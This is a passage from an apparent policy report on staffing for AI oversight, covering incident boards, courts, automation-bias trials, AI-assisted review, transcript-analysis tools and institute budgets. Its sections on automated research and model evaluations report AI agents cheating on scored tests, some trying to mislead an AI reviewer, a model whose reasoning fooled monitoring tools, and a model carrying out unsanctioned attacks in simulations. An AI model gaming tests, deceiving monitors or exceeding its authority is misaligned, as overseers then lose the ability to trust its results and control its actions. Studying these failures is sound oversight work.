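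The NTSB can operate with 400 people partly because it relies on outside experts. It can make the manufacturer, the airline and others parties to an investigation, and their engineers help establish the facts under the board's direction but don't write the conclusions. OpenAI's researchers helped METR in a similar way, but as a favour. An AI board with the NTSB's arrangement could stay fairly small and still use the developer's knowledge, provided it had enough specialists of its own to notice when the developer's explanation was wrong.

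The size of an investigation board would depend on how many incidents it took on. If each serious incident needed five people for three months, 20 incidents a year would require 25 full-time-equivalent investigators, and 200 would require 250. A board could limit the number by choosing only cases likely to teach something new, as accident investigators in several countries do for minor events. Even in a year with few incidents, it would need a core of perhaps 15 or 20 people, because it cannot wait until an incident happens to recruit specialists in security, model behaviour and human error.

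There are two objections to the aviation model. The first is that an aircraft design stays in service for decades, so a finding after 18 months is still useful, whereas an AI model may be obsolete by then. An AI board would have to publish interim findings within weeks, which requires more people at the start of each case. The second is that the board may not learn of an incident at all. A plane crash is hard to miss, but several victims of the AI attacks did not notice them. A board that relied on voluntary disclosure would see only what companies found and chose to report, so it would need either mandatory reporting or the staff and computing power to search developers' records itself.

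Arnold and Llerena want such a body in the United States. In an article that Common Dreams quotes, they write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They call for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony, its own staff and the ability to work with outside experts such as METR. Without outside experts, a new agency would have to compete for the few people who have done this work before. But if METR supplies experts to the agency and also has agreements with the companies, the agency will need a rule for cases where METR evaluated the model before the incident.

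Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. It would use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to assess the cause and inform Congress's response.

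This could get facts to lawmakers quickly, but it won't add much investigative capacity. A caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power or staff of its own, so members' existing aides would do the work with help from whoever agreed to talk to them. A company could decline to talk, as it could with METR. The House could give a select committee on AI subpoena power and a budget. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reporting, which would at least give any future investigator a list of cases.

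### Courts and their experts

The NTSB's founders took care to separate its investigations from court cases. US law bars litigants from using the board's reports in suits for damages, so that witnesses can speak more freely and the board doesn't become an unpaid expert for one side. An AI board under the same rule would reduce accidents but not the courts' workload, because each side in a lawsuit would still have to pay experts to establish the facts again.

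Many disputes over AI don't require technical experts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a single member of a Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that the airline had to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The member could decide the case from the conversation, the airline's actual policy and the ordinary law of misrepresentation, without knowing how the chatbot produced the wrong answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

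Other cases raise harder questions but never reach a verdict. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the product was defective. Settlements save judges time but leave later judges with few decisions to follow.

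California's suit against OpenAI could require far more work, since the state alleges more than 80 losses of control. Investigating 80 incidents as thoroughly as OpenAI's team investigated the Hugging Face attack would take between 1,440 and 6,720 person-days, or about seven to 34 years of one person's work. Most of the incidents were probably much smaller than that attack, and lawyers will concentrate on a few. But each side would want its own experts, which would double the demand for people who can read agents' transcripts. The judge would have no staff to repeat the experts' analysis.

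Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a US federal court appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides can question. In civil cases, the parties normally pay the expert. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can also appoint a special master, typically an experienced lawyer or specialist, to manage a complicated part of the case or supervise compliance with an order. Either could help in a dispute over AI, for example by drawing a fair sample of transcripts before the two sides argue about how to interpret them.

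Judges have seldom used neutral experts, however. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), only about a fifth had ever appointed one, and around half of those had done so only once. Many judges thought the procedure was for exceptional cases and preferred to leave the evidence to the parties. That survey is more than thirty years old, and AI cases may count as exceptional. If so, the courts will look for neutral experts in a field where most experts have worked for a developer, received computing credits from one or hope to work with one again.

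A court order can also create lasting oversight jobs. The 2002 judgment in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a technical committee of three software experts to monitor compliance. The committee had access to the company's source code and staff, and could hire help, all at Microsoft's expense. It lasted until 2011. Its work was close to what embedded evaluators do now, except that Microsoft could not end it. If California wins an order against OpenAI, a similar committee would be one way to enforce it, and its few members could have more authority than a much larger team of invited evaluators.

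### Evidence produced by machines

Courts will increasingly have to judge AI-written analyses as well as AI conduct. For example, a lawyer who wanted to use the thousand pages that METR's analysis agents produced would have to explain how the agents reached their conclusions and how often they were wrong. Even the people who used the agents could not fully explain this.

A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would address part of this problem. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published it in August 2025 for comment until 16 February 2026. On the usual timetable for federal rules, it could not take effect before December 2027.

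Supporters argue that the rule would stop parties from avoiding scrutiny by presenting a machine's conclusion without a witness who can answer questions about it. Critics reply that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence, and that a special route for machine evidence might encourage parties to do without experts. The rule could therefore increase or reduce demand. Most parties would probably decide that it is safest to prove an AI tool reliable by calling someone who has tested it, which would create more work for evaluators as witnesses. Judges would also spend more time in pretrial hearings, deciding whether a tool's error rate was acceptable for the purpose.

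There is little evidence on whether judges are ready to decide cases about AI failures. A UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court workers in 96 countries, published in 2024, found that 44 per cent had used AI tools in their work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had provided guidelines or training. The respondents were not a representative sample, and the survey was mainly about using AI. A judge may be good at drafting with a chatbot and still be unable to tell which of two experts is right about why an agent ignored its instructions. Counting training courses wouldn't measure readiness either, because judges decide cases about medicine and engineering without being doctors or engineers. A better study would give judges realistic AI disputes with a known answer and compare their decisions with and without a neutral expert.

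### Should the judge be human?

The strongest practical argument for using AI judges is that many people never get a hearing. A dispute over C$800 is hardly worth a lawyer's fee, but an AI system could decide thousands of such disputes at little cost, with a right of appeal to a person. It could also be more consistent. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a mock war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with about thirty US federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and depended little on how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges' decisions had tended to do the opposite.

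That result favours the model if courts should apply rules evenly, but it shows a weakness if judges should notice when a rule produces an unjust result. The experiment had no correct answer against which to score anyone, and newer models may behave differently. As discussed above under accountability, the legitimacy of a ruling also depends on more than its accuracy.

An AI judge would have particular difficulty with cases about AI conduct. The most capable models come from the companies most likely to be defendants, and METR's experience suggests that a model may be too ready to accept another model's account of itself. Similarly, when Anthropic tested new monitoring tools on the first three incidents, the tools would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they took the model's reasoning as evidence that it was operating in a simulation. In court, a well-paid lawyer would deliberately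 try to persuade the judge. Human judges can be misled too, but a losing party can appeal to other judges who do not all share the same training, whereas every copy of an AI judge might accept the same bad argument.

These are good reasons to leave decisions on novel or serious claims to a person. They are weaker for small disputes like the one over the Air Canada fare, where the alternative to an AI decision may be no decision. A human judge can also still rely on AI indirectly. With 1,300 transcripts in evidence, the judge will read summaries, and an AI system will have written many of them.

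More disputes over AI will not automatically produce more judges. Congress fixes the number of federal judgeships by statute, and state legislatures control their courts' budgets. A developer can hire another expert within weeks, but a court with too many cases will usually take longer to decide them.

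## Experiments and field measurements: people checking AI, and AI checking AI

A judge who relies on an AI-written summary of the evidence has to notice when the summary is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people, mostly doctors, catch AI errors, and have begun to measure how much checking AI can do without people. Both questions bear on the automation share, but most of the experiments cover work that only resembles oversight, and none measures that share directly.

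### Do people notice when AI is wrong?

People who work with automated systems tend to accept the machine's answer even when they have evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, if they wished. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for one group and gave the other group error-free suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the chatbot and that those with flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. The medical newsletter AI-Rx puts the average score at 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and about 14 points lower with flawed advice.

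Both groups in the trial had AI, so the gap between them measures the harm done by errors in its advice, not the harm done by using AI, which is how AI-Rx presents it. The trial also doesn't support AI-Rx's conclusion that education can't fix the gap, because every participant had taken the course and there were no untrained physicians to compare them with.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

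In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support, and in 38 of them, about 7 per cent, they gave up a correct judgment because of wrong advice. This rate can't be compared with the much higher mammography rates, because those cover only wrong suggestions, while the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Correct advice led the experts to fix a wrong judgment 29 times. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger, which matters for evaluators who have access to a model for only a few days.

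The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that is closer to oversight work. The 2,784 participants reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested, much as an evaluator might when labelling transcripts. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A developer of auditing tools could deal with the first problem cheaply by making labels as easy to reject as to accept.

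Auditors may be more suspicious than doctors, since finding faults is their job. None of these trials measures how many hours AI could save auditors. But the trials do suggest that an hour spent approving AI's answers is worth less than an hour of independent checking, so an audit firm shouldn't count the two as equal.

### Rules that require a human check

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm, because people mostly can't perform the oversight they are assigned, but their presence makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can then adopt the system and blame the overseer when it fails. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works.

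People often argue that training and better design can improve human performance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The AI's explanations also helped when checking them was easy compared with solving the problem alone, but in other experiments they increased over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

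An auditor who must reach her own conclusion before seeing the AI's spends as long on the case as she would have without AI, so the automation share for that case is zero. A firm could limit the extra time by requiring this for only a random tenth of its transcripts. The automation share for reading would then be at most 90 per cent, but the firm would have a running estimate of how often its AI is wrong and how often its staff catch the error.

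That estimate is the kind of evidence Green asks for, so his argument and the reply are compatible. His criticism applies mainly to rules that require a person's approval without testing whether that person catches mistakes. A rule that required testing reviewers with planted errors and publishing the share they catch would be harder to use as an excuse for a bad system.

### What happened to code review

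Software companies have already had to check a rapidly growing volume of AI work. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reads before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

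The company reached the goal in ten months. It produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer handled about twice as many, with AI doing much of the extra review work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
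| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because volume tripled, these shares imply that about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before received some human review and about 1.7 times as many received written comments. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, so most of the added human review was silent approval, the kind least likely to find problems.

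If the number of reviewers had grown as fast as the number of pull requests, the company would have needed twice as many reviewers as it had. This doesn't establish an automation share of about 50 per cent, because nobody recorded the hours that reviewers spent, and that figure would also require the quality of checking to have stayed acceptable. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes led to more bug fixes. They caution that these measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

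The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and they wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes. This is evidence about oversight within AI development, but it covers only the code that developers publish.

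*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 13 to 23 per cent let it write review comments autonomously. Many also edited, checked or discussed the comments that AI wrote, which reduces the time AI saves. For example, if AI takes over 60 of 100 hours of review and people spend 15 hours checking its comments, the automation share is 45 per cent.

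Code review is better evidence than a medical trial because it involves real checks of AI's work. But a reviewer inside a software company wants to ship the product and mainly checks whether the code works. An outside auditor has to check whether the developer's account of its system is true, which often means looking for things that nobody submitted for review.

### Automated researchers and automated reviewers

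AI can take over more of a task when a computer can score the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and started again. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

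For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At about $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for that long would cost $128, not counting the computing power for training. One researcher cost up to $1,200 for the day.

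The contest was uneven because the people had one attempt and no score to learn from, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

This was safety research rather than oversight, but institute staff also run fixed sets of tests and score the results. A very high share of that work could be automated once suitable tests exist. The choice of tests would still matter a great deal, because when the agents worked to improve their score on a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

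An automated monitor found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so copies of one model were checking each other. The count excludes any cheating that this system missed.

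Agents did much worse on questions without an automatic score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and $3,000 in AI credits to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and the original researchers, who graded the results, rejected both. A different model failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The sample is very small. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

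The AI reviewers that commented on the agents' drafts raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, for example that the agents had hand-picked their examples. However, the most damaging objections appeared among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A regulator could likewise use AI to list the weaknesses in a developer's risk assessment, but would still need someone to recognise the one that should delay a release.

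The agents' own AI reviewer did not recommend accepting either paper in any round of revision. This is weak evidence that it could judge quality, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

### Tools for reading what agents did

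Routine tests, like the incidents of 2026, produce more transcripts than people can realistically read. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of transcripts when it tests a model, many dozens of pages long. AISI's case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 transcripts. If they averaged 24 pages and a person needed two minutes a page, reading them all would take about 5,100 hours, or a year's work for three people.

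*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that AISI has built for longer runs. An evaluator first defines the kinds of behaviour to look for, with help from subject experts if necessary. Ordinary software then extracts recorded facts, such as when an agent started a helper agent, and an AI judge labels what the agent was doing at each step. The evaluator gets a timeline and can click any label on it to see the original text.

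Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on an agent's attempt at one of the research questions from Kirgis's study. The run generated about 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Transect laid out the main agent's 580 outputs as a labelled timeline. Only two were labelled as forming hypotheses, which fits the finding that agents produced few new ideas, though the AI judge may have missed others.

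The tool could save an enormous amount of reading time, but Pilditch and colleagues did not measure the saving or compare the AI judge's labels with those of human experts. The judge labelled every output five times and gave the same answer each time for about 82 per cent of them. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but not that they are correct, because a model can make the same mistake five times. The tool also recorded 922 cases in which one agent read a file that another had written, but could not classify the purpose of 558 of them.

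A simpler check in the same study shows how people and software might divide the work. The researchers searched three public registries for the 46 references in the agent's paper and found matches for 28, including eight by title alone. That left 18 for a person to investigate. If a person had checked all 46 by hand, most of the time would have gone to references that were fine.

Government institutes already combine human and AI checking. The American institute, CAISI, uses AI to search transcripts for signs that a model cheated on its tests. After agents acted without authorisation in one of its cyber tests, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. Neither account gives the staff hours. In a better experiment, researchers would plant known faults in a set of transcripts and give them to two teams, one with the AI tool and one without. Comparing the hours each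 team needed to find the same proportion of faults would give an automation share for real oversight work.

### Help for judges who cannot check alone

Judges and regulators sometimes have to assess an answer that they lack the knowledge or time to check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a debate between two AIs can help. People chose between two answers to a question about a text they couldn't read, while two AI debaters who could read it argued for opposite answers and supported them with quotations. People chose correctly 88 per cent of the time with the debate, compared with 60 per cent without it. A court hearing two opposing experts is in a similar position, but the experiment's questions had definite answers in the text, which a dispute over whether a developer took reasonable care does not.

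Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) studied a more practical task, finding bugs in code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their AI critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. The people helped by removing false alarms, which probably takes fewer hours than searching for bugs but still requires someone who understands code.

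Adding a person to an AI system doesn't always improve the result. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The automation share in that trial was negative because AI added to the physicians' hours. An audit firm might accept longer hours in return for better audits, but it would then need more auditors.

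### Which parts of an audit AI can take over

The evidence differs so much between tasks that a single automation share for "oversight" would mislead. The table divides the 2,000-hour audit from the earlier example into five tasks. The hours and automation shares are invented, but their order follows the evidence.

| Task | Hours without AI | Automation share | Human hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
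| Run and score standard tests | 900 | 95% | 45 |
| Read transcripts and logs | 600 | 90% | 60 |
| Choose what to test and design new tests | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| Interview staff | 150 | 10% | 135 |
| Decide what risk is acceptable and write the opinion | 150 | 20% | 120 |
| **Whole audit** | **2,000** | **76%** | **480** |

In this example, AI does nearly all the testing and reading, yet its share of the total work is only 76 per cent. If it took over all of both tasks, people would still have 375 hours of work, and AI's share would be 81 per cent. That is short of the 90 per cent needed to keep the workforce from growing if audits increase tenfold. To reach 90 per cent, AI would also have to take over three-fifths of the other work.

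Choosing what to test is hard to automate because nobody can score a test for a fault that hasn't been thought of. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their method, since agents have nothing to improve against until someone builds a test. AI can suggest tests, and a good new test can be used in every developer's audit, so this work need not grow with the number of audits.

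None of these experiments covers interviews. AI could ask hundreds of employees standard questions and compare their answers with the company's records, which no small team could do. But an employee worried about a manager's decision may speak more freely to a person who can promise confidentiality than to software that records everything. Interviewers also have to notice evasive answers and decide whether to press further.

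Whether a risk is acceptable depends on whose safety is at stake and what they would gain. AI can estimate the probability of an accident and set out the options. An experiment can test that estimate, but it can't show whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident is acceptable.

### Will the results hold for better models?

Many of the medical trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o or a simulated system with a high error rate. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, which would make the combined system safer but mean that human checkers catch fewer errors per case. In the mammography experiment, the AI was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, and the most experienced radiologists still rated 46 per cent of those correctly, so they avoided an AI error about once in seven cases. If the AI had been wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the radiologists had rated the same share of those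 correctly, they would have avoided an error about once in 220 cases.

They would probably have done worse than that, because people tend to overlook what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. As AI improves and its errors become rarer, it makes less sense to have people review a steady stream of its answers. Their time is better spent on planted faults, random samples and the cases that automated checks flag.

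Better models are not necessarily easier to oversee. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Each finding adds work for evaluators, who have to secure the test environment and check whether the model earned a good score without cheating.

The results on automated research may become outdated quickly. Most of the specialists whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The agents' judgment about research could improve just as unexpectedly, which would raise the automation share for the tasks in the table where people now seem most necessary.

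Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, close to the 72 per cent of the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the prospect of using today's models to oversee their successors. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of capability, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 had worked on. Checking a much stronger model, or finding a fault outside the list, would be harder.

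## Staff and budget records of government bodies

Decisions about what to test and which risks are acceptable are hard to hand over to AI, so a government that wants to make them independently needs its own specialists. The number it employs measures funded demand for such staff. The best records come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

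| Body | Staff | Budget | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025, of whom 90 technical; over 100 technical in 2026 | £66 million a year (about $88 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Tests models by agreement |
| EU AI Office | About 145 in August 2026, of whom 71 in two enforcement units | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 | Can demand access, fine developers and restrict models |
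| US CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's in July 2026 | About $15 million in the 2026 budget year | Tests models by agreement |
| Canada's AI safety institute | – | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Research and testing only |
| Australia's AI safety institute | – | A$29.9 million, announced in December 2025 | Research and testing only |
| EU national authorities | Set by each country | Set by each country | Can demand documents and fine companies |

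The staff totals cover different kinds of work. AISI's 250 included policy and operations staff. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, four of which mostly promote AI, for example in robotics, health and public services. The closest comparison is therefore between AISI's roughly 100 technical staff and the AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40 people.

### How the British institute hires

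The AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a government department, but its founders wanted it to work like "a startup in the government", according to its website. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that this design freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees, which probably refers to technical staff alone.

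The institute departs from ordinary civil service rules in two main ways. The first is pay. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times. In AISI's 2025 job advertisements, that figure was made up of a base salary of £68,770 at the top technical grade and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance more than doubled the salary without changing the pay scale for everyone else in the department.

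The second is nationality. Most civil service jobs are open only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other Europeans, but AISI advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Xander Davies, an American who leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

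Besides paying salaries, AISI has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing and can award more than £15 million in research grants, so some of the work it pays for happens elsewhere. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at £66 million a year. Funding for that long lets managers offer candidates posts of more than one year.

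AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget added £120 million. If AISI spends this over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60 per cent. The same budget provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This appears to be the first public money set aside for AI incident investigators. At about £260,000 per person per year, including overheads, the £40 million would pay for 50 people for three years. On the earlier estimate, 20 serious incidents a year would need 25 investigators. However, some of the money will go on computing, and many of the staff may be responding to attacks rather than investigating incidents.

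### Conflicting totals for the EU AI Office

In 2026, published figures for the AI Office's staff ranged from 125 to 165, and figures for the people overseeing the most capable models ranged from 35 to over 40. Most of the differences arise because the sources used different dates and counted different things.

| When | Figure | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Whole office |
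| Spring or early summer 2026 | Over 140 | Whole office |
| Spring or early summer 2026 | Over 40 | AI safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates the most capable models |
| July 2026 | 38 | Additional staff |
| August 2026 | About 145 | Whole office |
| August 2026 | 71 | Safety unit and regulation unit together |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Further posts in those two units |

The total of over 140 is the best sourced. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, gave it in a parliamentary reply, along with the figure of over 40 for the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A Commission official gave a similar total, roughly 145, in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* in August. The figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and could reflect departures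 or exclude support staff.

It is less clear whether the 38 additional people had already joined the office. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes them as a new team that was about to start monitoring companies, but adding 38 people to an office of over 140 would have brought the August total to about 180, not 145. In a recruitment call, the European Commission (2026) estimates that about 40 jobs for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals will open over the course of 2027. The 38 and the 40 are probably the same posts, in which case adding them together would count them twice. Both numbers also resemble an older plan, reported by Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, to add 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a test scheme for companies.

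*The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026), an article that appears to be machine-written, gives the total of about 165. That equals the old figure of 125 plus the 40 new posts, so it is probably too low. Starting from 145, the office would have about 185 people at the end of 2027 if it filled every post and nobody left. The two enforcement units, which had 71 people according to *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026), would grow to about 111.

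That would still leave them well short of what critics have proposed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units together needed at least 200 people. Dagens PS reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 111 people worked on those models, the office would need to add another 49 between 2027 and 2030. The real gap is larger, because some of them will supervise AI products and help national authorities.

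The experts whom Stein and colleagues consulted estimated that evaluating ten new models a year would take 33 to 333 people, which gives a rough check on these proposals. The safety unit's staff are near the bottom of that range even if they do nothing else, and a target of 160 is near the middle. The range is too wide to show that 160 is right, but it suggests that an office of 36 to 40 evaluators must either test only a few models or rely heavily on what developers send it.

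### National authorities and smaller institutes

Most of the people who enforce the AI Act will eventually work for national governments, which have been slow to appoint them. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), 31 civil society organisations complained that countries had missed the August deadline to name their authorities. By Marcelin's count, most were still missing from the Commission's list the following March. Even a listed authority may not have hired anyone who understands AI. If each of the 27 countries employed just five AI specialists, together they would have 135, nearly as many people as the AI Office employs.

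As passed, the Act also required these authorities to set up a regulatory sandbox in each country, where companies test new AI systems under official supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) found serious difficulties in building the capacity to run them. Similar schemes for financial technology take up a lot of officials' time and help only a few selected companies. A small authority may therefore have to choose between helping companies comply and checking whether others have complied. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that regulating agents requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide.

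Other national governments have also started with small institutes. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. At American costs of about US$350,000 per person, that would pay for about 20 people, just above the 15 needed for three specialists in each of five subjects. Australia committed A$29.9 million in its National AI Plan. France, India, Japan, Singapore and China have set up similar institutes, according to The New York Times. A small institute can be good value if it shares tests with the others, but it has little spare capacity when several developers release models in the same month.

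### CAISI's budget and its place in government

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in the 2026 budget year, the same as in each of the previous two years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026)). Half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over the 2025 and 2026 budget years, brought its 2026 budget to $15 million. Without new money, CAISI's budget will fall by a third when the loan ends. The president has requested $27 million for 2027.

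Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, told a House hearing in July that CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason, a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

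The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours a larger CAISI. IFP estimated the cost of each task that the administration's own AI Action Plan gives the centre.

| Task | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million |
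| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | About $32 million |
| **Total** | **$84 million** |

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per person with benefits and other costs. It adds 10 per cent for overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contractors and computing. On these assumptions, $84 million would pay for about 185 people. IFP's minimal version, at $26 million, would pay for about 57 and run only basic tests. CAISI's current $15 million would pay for about 33.

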